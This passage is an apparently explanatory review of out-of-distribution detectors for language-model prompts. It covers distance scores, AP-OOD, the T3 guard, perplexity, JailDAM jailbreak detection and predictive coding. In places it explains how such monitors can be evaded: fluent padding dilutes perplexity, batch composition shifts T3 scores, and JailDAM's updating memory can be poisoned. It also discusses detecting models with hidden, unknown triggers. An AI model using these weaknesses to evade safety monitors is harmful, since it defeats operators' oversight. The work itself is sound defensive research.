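where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides the squared gap in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance and adds up the results.

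Suppose the reference vectors have an average of (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4. The second point is much more unusual because reference vectors often differ from the average by 2 in the first coordinate but almost never in the second.

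The off-diagonal entries of Σ make the distance larger for unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose one coordinate measures the length of a bank customer's message and the other its formality, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A fairly long, fairly formal message at (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0. An equally long but informal message at (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, though neither value is unusual alone.

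Ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by their probability under a single Gaussian. If the reference set has several clusters, such as the bank's questions about cards and about mortgages, inputs that fall between the clusters score as familiar, as they do under the Hopfield score with a single average.

Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the matrix has over a million entries, and it can't be inverted if it is estimated from fewer examples than dimensions. Hofmann and colleagues ran into this limit with a variant of the method that fits a second covariance matrix to outliers, which they could test only with 1,024 or more outliers. Saghir's few hundred examples per task would be too few for the plain method at this size, unless the operator first shortened the vectors or simplified the matrix.

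### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour score stores all the reference vectors and measures the distance from the new prompt's vector to the k-th closest of them. It makes no assumption about the shape of the reference set, so it works even when the vectors form several clusters.

Choosing k greater than 1 makes the score less sensitive to stray examples. Suppose the reference vectors lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, where 10 is a spam message logged by mistake. A new message at 10.5 is only 0.5 away from the nearest example, so with k = 1 it looks familiar. With k = 2, the score is the distance to the second-nearest example, which is 8.5. But if k is too large, a rare but legitimate kind of request can look unfamiliar, because it may have only a handful of examples.

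Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour score treats a gap of 2 the same in every direction. Neither is consistently better. On the news model's reading part, Hofmann and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance missed 40 percent of out-of-distribution texts on average and the nearest-neighbour score missed 61 percent, but on the writing part the nearest-neighbour score did slightly better. Ganguly and colleagues tested both on six benchmarks of toxic text, and the nearest-neighbour score was better every time, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 against 0.62 to 0.73. In a separate illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, they got 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for ordinary distance from the average. Allowing for spread can therefore help a great deal, but a good result on one pair of collections is weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

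### What averaging loses

Both scores start from one vector per text, and averaging the token vectors to get it can erase the difference between normal and OOD texts. Hofmann and colleagues show this with texts of two tokens, each with a vector of two numbers. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where normal tokens never occur. Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them, however much data the operator collects.

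Something similar could happen with a long prompt that contains one strange sentence. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 are unusual, they get only 2 percent of the weight in the average.

### How AP-OOD chooses what to average

AP-OOD, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, keeps the general form of Mahalanobis distance but replaces the plain average. It starts by rewriting the squared distance as a sum over D directions, where D is the length of the vectors:

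d²(z) = Σ_j (w_j·z − w_j·μ)²

Each vector w_j sets a direction and a weight. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the two vectors are (½, 0) and (0, 2). For the point (0, 2), the first term is 0 and the second is 4² = 16, so the distance is √16 = 4, as before.

AP-OOD then averages the tokens separately for each direction w_j. It uses attention weights at inverse temperature β, with w_j as the query and the text's tokens as the stored patterns. A token that points along w_j gets a large weight, so averaging no longer hides its contribution.

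AP-OOD pools the reference set in the same way, treating the tokens of all the reference texts as one long text. The score for each direction is the squared difference between the pooled values for the new text and the reference set, and the total distance is the sum of these scores.

In the toy texts, with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a normal text have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. Their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled value is about 1.93. The reference set consists of such texts, so its pooled value is also 1.93 and the normal text's distance from it is 0. In an OOD text both dot products are 0, so the pooled value is 0 and the squared distance is about 3.7. A plain average would give 0 for both the normal and the OOD text.

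### Learning the directions

AP-OOD learns the directions from normal texts by minimising

L = (average of d² over the reference texts) − Σ_j log ‖w_j‖²

The first term keeps normal texts close to the reference value. On its own, it would shrink every w_j to zero, which would put all texts, normal or not, at distance zero. The logarithm prevents this by making the loss very large as any w_j approaches zero.

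With β = 0, all tokens get equal weight and every pooled vector is a plain average. If there are also D directions and the texts have equal length, the distance formula becomes exactly Mahalanobis distance. Minimizing the loss also sets the right scale. Along an axis where the averages have variance v, a vector of length r contributes r²v − log r² to the loss, which is lowest at r² = 1/v. For variances of 4 and 0.25, this gives lengths of ½ and 2, the same as before.

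However, training at β = 0 doesn't have to recover the full Mahalanobis distance. At those lengths the loss is about 2.4 along the first axis and −0.4 along the second. Each direction lowers its own part of the loss separately, so all of them can end up on the second axis, leaving the first unmeasured. This may be why AP-OOD with β = 0 missed 58.64 percent of OOD texts in the summarisation test, compared with 39.69 percent for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. When β is above zero, the loss has many separate minima, and Hofmann and colleagues suggest that additional directions help by finding more of them.

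The best setting in that comparison was β = 0.25, with 3.96 percent missed, compared with 18.16 percent at β = 2 and 25.42 percent at 1/√D, the standard setting for attention (about 0.03 here). The researchers chose β and the number of directions for their main results by using a separate sample of web text as outliers, even for the version that trains only on normal texts. An operator without outliers can't do this, so choosing β is as hard here as with the Hopfield energy.

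### Results on summaries and translations

The main test used PEGASUS, a summarisation model, trained on BBC articles from the XSUM collection. Hofmann and colleagues fitted each detector to 100,000 of these articles and tested it on four other collections. The table covers detectors that used vectors from the part of the model that reads the article, and gives the percentage of OOD texts each one missed when it accepted 95 percent of normal articles. Deep SVDD, the best of the earlier methods here, trains a small network to map the reference vectors into a small sphere, then measures distance from the sphere's centre.

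| OOD texts | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.16 | 99.39 | 74.20 | 12.88 |
| Newsroom articles | 64.02 | 88.49 | 36.05 | 5.78 |
| Reddit posts | 2.43 | 51.26 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.17 | 3.09 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Average | 39.69 | 60.56 | 27.84 | 4.67 |

Almost all of the improvement from 27.84 to 4.67 percent comes from the two news collections. Mahalanobis distance and Deep SVDD already separate chat and Reddit posts from BBC articles. CNN articles are much harder to separate from BBC articles because they cover the same topics and differ in house style, and tracking individual tokens helps most there. When the researchers looked at which tokens got the most weight in a few OOD texts, they found it hard to trace a text's strangeness to any one token or small group, so it isn't easy to explain why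 the method flags a text.

The gain was much smaller on translation from English to French. AP-OOD missed 70.37 percent of OOD texts on average, compared with 77.08 percent for the best earlier method, and a detector that misses that many isn't much use. Some of the test sets were close to the training data, and on one set of news sentences AP-OOD missed about 94 percent.

Example outliers improve detection when an operator has them. Trained with 10,000 passages of web text as outliers, AP-OOD missed only 0.11 percent in the summarisation test. An ordinary classifier trained on the same passages missed 0.97 percent, so suitable outliers solve most of the problem without a special distance measure.

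AP-OOD is slower than Mahalanobis distance but still adds little to the total running time. For 32 texts of 512 tokens, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and Mahalanobis distance took 0.5. The model took 28 milliseconds to read the texts and about 35 seconds to write the summaries.

### A general language model

Summarisation models have a narrow job, so there is a clear idea of a normal input. To get closer to the models behind chat systems, Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model trained on the Pile, a large and very mixed collection of text. The Pile served as the normal data. These are the AUROCs for five kinds of OOD text, with perplexity, which measures prediction error, for comparison:

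| OOD texts | Mahalanobis | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.353 | 0.651 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.547 | 0.483 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.755 | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| Clinical records | 0.757 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Tweets | 0.979 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.678 | 0.776 | 0.867 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The posts tended to lie closer to the Pile's average than other texts from the Pile did. One possible reason is that the average of a very mixed collection isn't typical of anything in it, and plain informal English may happen to lie nearer to that average than many of the more specialised texts do. An operator therefore couldn't rely on distance to flag abusive posts like these, because they tended to score as more familiar than the other texts.

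AP-OOD ranks the 4chan posts much better, but its AUROC of 0.880 overstates its usefulness. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal texts, it still missed 88 percent of the posts. This can happen if a small share of normal texts get very high strangeness scores, because the threshold must then be high enough to accept most of those texts. Averaged over the five collections, AP-OOD missed 55.81 percent and perplexity missed 59.25 percent, a much narrower gap than the AUROCs suggest.

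### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A prompt can also be ordinary as text but make a model process it in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such cases in the model's internal features. This matters because a model may respond to something in its inputs that its supervisors don't know about, and they could then reward the wrong behaviour without realising it. A detector that flags these cases would let them investigate or discard the training examples involved.

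Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this idea on models trained to behave oddly under certain conditions. They fitted detectors to examples from a training environment, then used them to flag test examples that differed substantially from the training ones. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the techniques may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

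That fits the uneven results for plain distances. An operator who finds a layer and score that work on one model should expect to retest them after switching to another.

### Neighbourhoods in three encoders

Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, adapts a method for images. It runs each prompt through three separate text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) instead of using the internal vectors of the model it protects. It scales every vector to length 1, then measures how the prompt fits into the neighbourhoods around it.

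T3 draws a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. The balls are small where reference prompts are crowded and large where they are sparse. T3 also draws a ball around each new prompt, but this one reaches the k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch. For each encoder, it computes four features of the new prompt:

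- **Precision** is 1 if the prompt lies inside at least one reference prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
- **Recall** is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

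T3 computes four features with each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. The last step fits a model of how these numbers are distributed for safe prompts. One version of T3 uses a mixture of Gaussians, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal examples. Prompts with unlikely combinations of features get high anomaly scores.

The main description of T3's 40,000-prompt reference set lists three sources (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant), but the appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf conversations. Ganguly and colleagues note that even the approved answers in that collection contain a lot of profanity, so the reference set is only loosely "safe". T3 doesn't need all 40,000 prompts, since its AUROC reached about 0.9 with 1,000.

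### Toxicity and over-refusal

On six benchmarks of toxic and hateful text, T3 produced few false alarms. The table shows the percentage of safe prompts that each system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the toxic ones. The T3 results are for its one-class version. Perspective API is a commercial service that rates toxicity, and the other two systems are guard models.

| Benchmark | T3 | Perspective API | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
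|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 17.2 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 67.4 |
| Davidson | 3.5 | 10.7 | 22.2 | 61.7 |
| HASOC | 18.6 | 40.6 | 52.1 | 82.3 |
| HatEval | 4.1 | 40.7 | 25.9 | 81.2 |
| OffensEval | 2.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 75.2 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 | 91.1 |

Ganguly and colleagues describe a 37-fold reduction in the false-positive rate over the best baseline on OffensEval, but that figure compares T3 with DuoGuard. Compared with Perspective API, T3 reduces the rate about 26-fold on OffensEval and only threefold on Davidson, and it does worse than Perspective API on Civil Comments. Several other guard models have a rate of 100 percent in the full results, partly because they answer only yes or no. If such a model catches fewer than 95 percent of toxic texts, it can reach 95 percent only by flagging everything.

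The tests are also easier than they sound. The toxic examples come from the benchmarks, which consist largely of tweets and online comments, while the safe examples are held-out instructions from the same mix as the reference set. Even a polite tweet looks quite different from an instruction, so T3 could do well by detecting tweets, and these results can't show how much of its success comes from detecting toxicity. T3 also performs steadily across languages, with an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. But the test doesn't pair them with harmless prompts in each language, so it can't show whether T3 is responding to the toxicity or to the language.

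OR-Bench is a harder test in this respect because it includes safe prompts that tend to trigger refusals by sounding dangerous, along with toxic prompts that a model should refuse. T3 flagged 22.2 percent of the safe prompts with the Gaussian mixture and 25.2 percent with the one-class version. DuoGuard flagged 43.5 percent, PolyGuard flagged 53.2 percent, and Llama Guard 3 flagged the fewest, at 14.8 percent. Adding a language model's written safety analysis to each prompt made T3 worse.

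For this test, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts instead of the general set. These prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, and they come from the same source as the 1,500 in the test. The result shows that an operator can reduce over-refusal by adding examples of borderline requests to the reference set. A detector fitted to ordinary instructions would probably still flag such requests, because the method flags whatever is unusual, but this test doesn't cover that case. T3's results are much more mixed on benchmarks of jailbreaks and plainly worded harmful requests.

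T3's very low false-alarm rates also seem to depend on the choice of encoders. In another experiment with larger embedding models, the one-class version flagged about 40 percent of safe prompts on OffensEval, up from 2 percent in the main results. That was still far better than the older OOD scores, which all flagged more than 90 percent in the same experiment.

### Running cost

Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, widely used software for running language models, to check responses as the model generated them. T3 examined each response about every 20 tokens, in batches of 32, and could stop any that it flagged. Generating responses to 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds with T3 and 6.34 without, a 1.5 percent increase. For 5,000 prompts, the times were 40.29 and 38.01 seconds, a 6 percent increase. The overhead is small because T3 runs mostly when the graphics processor would otherwise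 be idle.

The timing test used a tiny model, OPT-125M, to write the responses. This makes the test harder, because a fast model leaves T3 little idle time in which to run. But the test used only 1,000 reference prompts. T3 compares each new text with every reference prompt, so using the full 40,000 would take more computation.

T3 can also check responses after the model finishes them. It took 60 to 156 milliseconds to check a batch of 8 to 64 responses this way, somewhat longer than DuoGuard and much less than PolyGuard, which took 256 to 374 milliseconds. Llama Guard took 2.7 seconds for a batch of 32.

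### Scores that depend on the rest of the batch

Recall and coverage have an odd property for a safety check, which is that a prompt's features depend on which other prompts arrive with it. Suppose the reference prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and k = 1. Here are the features of an ordinary prompt at 2.5 and an attack at 6, each in a batch with one other prompt:

| Prompt | Other prompt in the batch | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
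|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at 2.5 | Ordinary, at 3.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Attack, at 6 | Attack, at 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, at 6 | Ordinary, at 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

When the attack arrives with a similar attack, its ball is small and contains no reference prompts. When the same attack arrives with an ordinary prompt, its ball extends to 3.5 and contains the reference prompt at 4, so its recall and coverage look closer to those of an ordinary prompt.

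A benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of attacks, often close variations on each other. If they are scored together, their similarity makes them easier to detect. A public service might get one attack among 10,000 ordinary prompts, with no similar attack in the batch, so benchmark results may well be too optimistic.

These two features account for much of T3's accuracy. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 flagged roughly 20 to 35 percent of safe prompts when it used only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, and about 1 to 2 percent when it used all four features. These figures come from a separate experiment and are lower than some of the main results, so they are best compared only with each other. The 20 to 35 percent figure is probably more relevant to an operator who scores prompts one at a time, since a lone prompt has no neighbours in its batch and T3 can't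 draw its ball.

A prompt's recall depends on the size of the batch as well as its contents. Ganguly and colleagues prove that if the test prompts come from the same source as the reference set, the expected recall is k/n, where n is the number of prompts in the batch. To fit T3, they split the reference set in half and compare the halves. If the set has 40,000 prompts, a normal prompt's expected recall is k/20,000. In a live batch of 32 it would be k/32, about 600 times higher. Unless the operator corrects for this, ordinary prompts could look anomalous because the batch is small.

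The researchers acknowledge the role of the batch, calling recall and coverage "two-sample" statistics and relating them to classical tests of whether two sets of data come from the same source. Such tests are meant to judge a whole set, but a safety filter has to judge each prompt. The researchers report running times for several batch sizes, but not how accuracy changes with batch size or with the share of harmful prompts in the batch.

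One possible fix is to compare every new prompt with the same fixed batch of held-out safe prompts. A prompt's score would then no longer depend on what other users send, and the expected recall would stay constant. But attacks would no longer be scored alongside other attacks, which helps reveal them, so the operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

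## Scoring surprise by prediction error

Unlike a distance score, a prediction-error score does not need stored prompts for comparison. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a prompt, and its training text has already determined which tokens get high probabilities. An operator only has to record how poorly the model predicts the prompt's tokens.

### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of the token at position t is

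−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability the model gave that token after reading the ones before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0 nats, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9. Perplexity averages the surprisals over a whole text and takes the exponential of the result.

Suppose a customer writes "My card is lost" to the bank's support chat, and the model assigns these invented probabilities:

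| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| My | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| card | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| lost | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The mean is 1.90 nats, so the perplexity is e^1.90, or about 6.7. The model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing evenly among 6.7 tokens each time. If the customer writes "purple" instead of "lost", and the model gives "purple" a probability of 0.0001, that token scores 9.21 nats and the perplexity rises to about 45.

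Both figures depend on the model. Two models that split text into tokens differently will give different perplexities for the same message, so a threshold set on one can't be reused for the other. A bank and a hospital that use the same model get the same perplexity and the same logit energy for the same text. Either could make its perplexities reflect its own traffic by training the model further on that traffic, or by putting typical messages in front of each prompt before scoring it.

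### Dilution

Perplexity depends on the average surprisal across all tokens, so a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. If 190 tokens of a 200-token prompt have a surprisal of 2 nats and the other 10 have a surprisal of 9, the mean is (380 + 90)/200 = 2.35 nats and the perplexity is 10.5, compared with 7.4 without the strange tokens. An ordinary message with a few unusual names could easily reach 10.5, so a threshold low enough to catch this prompt would also catch many harmless ones. An attacker can weaken the signal further by adding more fluent text.

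One remedy is to average over a short window, slide the window along the prompt and keep the highest value. If the 10 strange tokens are next to each other, a 10-token window that covers them has a mean of 9 nats and a perplexity of about 8,100. If they are spread out, one in every 20 tokens, no window contains more than one of them, and the highest window mean is 2.7 nats, or a perplexity of about 15.

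The window also causes false alarms. Order numbers, foreign surnames and pasted web links are all hard to predict, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain one. Suppose an ordinary stretch of 10 tokens has a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the cutoff. A 200-token prompt contains 20 separate stretches and sets off a false alarm about 2 percent of the time. For a 2,000-token prompt, the rate is about 18 percent, so the cutoff would need to rise with prompt length.

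Neither version helps much when every token is fairly predictable, as may be the case in a jailbreak written in fluent English.

### Surprising things can be familiar, and unfamiliar things predictable

A kitchen without its fridge can be novel but not surprising. Familiar things can also be surprising, and *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) gives the example of a live fish in a desert. Perplexity measures only surprise, the mismatch with an expectation.

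The mismatch can be larger for familiar material than for new material. *Surprised at All the Entropy* reports that familiar films that took an unpredictable course evoked more brain activity than completely new films. The proposed reason is that people without firm expectations have few predictions that could turn out wrong.

Language models behave similarly. Suppose a model gives 99.9 percent probability to the next word of a famous line, and a user replaces that word with one the model gave a probability of 1 in 100,000. The replacement has a surprisal of 11.5 nats. In a kind of text absent from its training data, the model might spread its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, each with a surprisal of 6.9 nats. The misquoted line has the higher peak surprisal, although the other text is much less familiar.

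The opposite error, a low score for an unusual input, is worse for a detector. In a prompt that repeats one word 100 times, the first token might have a surprisal of 8 nats and the other 99 only 0.02 each, because the model soon predicts the repetition. The perplexity would be about 1.1, lower than that of any normal message, even though no customer writes like this.

This problem also occurs with images. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability of photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The models then gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers from a dataset they had never seen than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. This is partly because the house-number photographs are smoother and vary less, so their pixels are easier to predict.

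The most probable outcome can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Yet that sequence occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, because far more sequences have around 90 heads. A typical sequence has an average surprisal of 0.33 nats per toss, compared with 0.11 for all heads. A detector that looks only for high surprisal would therefore rate all heads as the most normal sequence, even though it rarely occurs.

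### Three corrections

Work after the 2019 result proposed several ways to repair the score. The first, a typicality test, flags an input if its surprisal is far from the usual value in either direction. This catches the repeated word and the 100 heads, but it misses foreign inputs whose surprisal is about average. It also works better on groups of inputs than on single ones, since surprisal varies a lot from one normal text to another.

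Ren and colleagues (2019) instead subtracted the log-probability under a second, "background" model, which captures what is easy or hard to predict in general. For text, an operator could compare a model trained on bank traffic with a general one. Here are some invented figures, in nats per token:

| Prompt | Bank model | Gap from the usual 2.0 | General model | General minus bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
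| Question about a card | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| One word repeated 100 times | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Chat about football | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Poem | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The bank model's surprisal alone ranks the repeated word as the most familiar prompt. The typicality test flags the repeated word and the poem but not the football chat. The score in the last column classifies all four prompts correctly, because only the card question has lower surprisal under the bank model than under the general model. This difference in surprisal is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, the form used in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It is the best possible score only if the general model describes the OOD inputs the system will receive, and nobody can guarantee that.

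Serrà and colleagues (2020) adjusted for an input's complexity, which they measured by its size after ordinary file compression. A simple image compresses to a very small file, so a high probability for it is only weak evidence that the image is familiar. The compressor in effect serves as the background model, which avoids training a second network. The method suits images better than prompts, because a compressor needs some length to find patterns and can barely shrink a 50-word message.

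### What a perfect probability model would not fix

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argued that even a perfect density model can't guarantee anomaly detection, because density depends on how the inputs are represented. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has a density of 1. Squaring each value turns 0.01 into 0.0001, where the density is 50, and 0.81 into 0.6561, where the density is about 0.6. The inputs and their frequencies haven't changed, but judged by density, the first now looks about 80 times as normal as the second.

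This applies directly to detectors that estimate a density over a model's vectors, because different layers or encoders represent the same prompts differently. It applies less directly to perplexity, because a text is a sequence of discrete symbols, and relabelling them doesn't change the sequence's probability.

Text has a related problem, though, because a model assigns probabilities to exact wordings. Suppose 10 percent of the bank's messages ask about a lost card, in 1,000 equally common wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 0.0001. If another 0.1 percent of messages are an automatic notice that always reads the same, the notice has a probability of 0.001. A perfect model would therefore assign the notice ten times the probability of any particular lost-card message, even though lost-card messages as a group are a hundred times as common.

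Recent results on text show the same weakness in a mild form. In Hofmann and colleagues' test with a small general model, perplexity did slightly worse than chance on company annual reports. Such reports contain a lot of stock phrasing, which may make them easy to predict even for a model that has read few of them. Low perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a prompt is normal. Perplexity did much better on the other four collections, though, so it clearly carries some information, and an operator can combine it with a guard model.

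### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. If an operator trains it only on normal examples, it learns to compress the kinds of variation found in those examples. The reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between the input and the rebuilt version, should be larger for inputs that vary in other ways.

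In the simplest case, the inputs are pairs of numbers, and normal pairs have two equal entries, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). The autoencoder can store each normal pair as its average and rebuild it perfectly. The pair (1, −1) has an average of 0, so the autoencoder rebuilds it as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. But it also rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly, even if no normal pair had entries above 3. Reconstruction error measures only departures from the learned pattern, so an extreme input that follows the pattern goes undetected.

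JailDAM (Nian et al., 2025) uses reconstruction error to detect jailbreaks of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The detector stores a set of unsafe concepts encoded with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same vector space. It describes each input by how closely the input matches these concepts. An autoencoder trained on benign inputs then reconstructs that description, and a large error marks the input as a possible attack. Training requires no examples of attacks, only a list of what counts as unsafe.

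JailDAM also updates its memory at test time so that the stored concepts can cover new kinds of attack. But this means the same input can get a different score from one week to the next, and anyone who can send inputs may be able to influence the memory.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, compared JailDAM with plain distance scores under JailDAM's own test conditions. They fitted the distance scores to 414 benign examples from one collection, MM-Vet v2. The benign test inputs were the remaining fifth of the same collection, and the attacks came from three others. The AUROCs were as follows, where LLaVA is one of the models under attack and FLAVA is a separate encoder:

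| Detector | Vectors from | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailbreakV-28K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| Nearest neighbours | FLAVA | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.950 | 0.887 |
| Nearest neighbours | LLaVA | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.964 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

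JailDAM does well, but Mahalanobis distance does better with no memory, autoencoder or updating. The two methods also use different vectors, so the table can't show whether the autoencoder helps or hurts. The results do suggest that the test is easy, because all the benign inputs come from a single collection and a detector can score highly just by recognising it. Hua and colleagues also found that detectors fitted only to benign data tend to flag new but harmless inputs as malicious.

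An operator can't tell from these figures how well JailDAM would work on a text-only chat service, because some of the attacks depend on images. FigStep, for example, is a typographical attack delivered through an image.

### Errors at every level

Perplexity measures only errors in predicting tokens. A prompt can have ordinary wording and a very odd meaning, or the reverse, and it would be useful to tell these cases apart. Predictive coding, an influential theory of the cortex, offers a way to do so.

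Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, describe a stack of layers in which each layer predicts the activity of the one below it. The lower layer compares the prediction with its actual activity and passes up only the prediction error. Low layers handle fine detail and high layers handle whole objects and scenes, though Millidge and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether deep artificial networks of this type divide these roles as clearly.

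The theory took hold after Rao and Ballard built a small working network in 1999. The network explained why some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bar that ends just outside the patch of the scene they cover, but not to one that continues well beyond it. In the network, a higher layer predicts that the bar will continue. If the bar ends, the prediction is wrong and the error neuron fires.

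In symbols, if x_l is the activity of layer l, its error is

ε_l = x_l − W f(x_{l+1})

where W is a table of learned weights and f is a fixed function. To score an input, the network holds the bottom layer at the input's values and adjusts the layers above until the total squared error stops falling. The squared error left at each layer is then a novelty score for that layer.

If each level of a network predicts the activity of the level below it, a question about a lost card written in a home-made cipher should produce a large error at the bottom, while a plainly worded request that no customer ever makes should produce one near the top. An ordinary language model doesn't make these downward predictions, so an operator would have to train an additional network to get them.

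### Familiarity from predictive coding

*Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy* (Li, Tang and Bogacz, 2025) tests whether the leftover error can serve as a familiarity signal. The new model deals with a weakness of the earlier model that recognised patterns by their Hopfield energy, which Bogacz had helped to develop. That model failed when the stored patterns had a lot in common.

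Their simplest network has one layer and predicts each neuron's value from the others. In the earlier example, bank messages vary in length and formality, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so the best prediction of either value is 0.9 times the other. For a long, formal message at (1, 1), both errors are 0.1, and the score, which is half the sum of the squared errors, is 0.01. For a long, informal message at (1, −1), the errors are 1.9 and −1.9, and the score is 3.61.

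Li and colleagues prove that, after training, this score is always a squared distance from the average of the stored patterns, measured after a transformation that depends on their covariance. The score is closely related to Mahalanobis distance but exaggerates the contrast between inputs. In the example, the informal message's squared Mahalanobis distance is 19 times the formal one's, while its network score is 361 times as high.

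The same analysis explains why the 1982 Hopfield energy does badly here. Up to a constant factor, that energy is −3.8 for (1, 1) and −0.2 for (1, −1), which correctly ranks (1, −1) as more novel. But the energy is 0 for a message of average length and formality, at (0, 0), so the most ordinary message gets the highest energy and looks the most novel.

The researchers compared the predictive coding network with both kinds of Hopfield energy and with two kinds of autoencoder. On random patterns with unrelated pixels, all did reasonably well. When every pair of pixels had a covariance of 0.4, the predictive coding network stayed accurate as the number of patterns grew, while the error rates of the others rose towards chance. On small photographs, it matched human performance in a classic experiment. People in that experiment viewed 10,000 pictures and could then pick the familiar one out of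 a pair 83 percent of the time.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the modern Hopfield energy. The formula used has no inverse temperature to adjust, and it equals a distance from the stored patterns only if they all have the same length. Photographs differ in brightness, so their vectors differ in length unless rescaled.

This experiment also tests whether the network recognises exact pictures, with the new ones coming from the same source as the old. The multi-layer version is more relevant to a prompt detector. Li and colleagues trained it on 100 handwritten images of the digit 4, then tested it on those images, on new 4s, and on 5s and 9s. At the bottom layer, the average scores of old and new 4s were about two standard deviations apart. At the top layer, old and new 4s scored almost the same while the 5s still scored high, so the top layer's score reflected whether the digit was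 new rather than whether the exact image was.

A single digit defines normal very narrowly, and a broader training set can weaken the signal. Fontaine and Alexandre (2025), in *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, trained a similar three-layer network on handwritten 4s and 7s. After training on 64 images, it reconstructed those better than new ones. After training on all 10,097, it reconstructed seen and unseen digits equally well, so the error no longer showed which images it had seen. This is partly what an operator wants, because a prompt detector should accept new messages of a normal kind. But a network trained on very varied traffic may also learn to reconstruct abnormal messages. The experiment didn't test that, since every image was a 4 or a 7.

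Some other models of the visual system produce familiarity signals in a similar way. *Hierarchical Novelty-Familiarity Representation in the Visual System by Modular Predictive Coding* (Vladimirskiy, Urbanczik and Senn, 2015) describes a modular model in which each level splits its input into familiar and novel parts and passes information about the familiar part upwards. Higher levels send no predictions back down.

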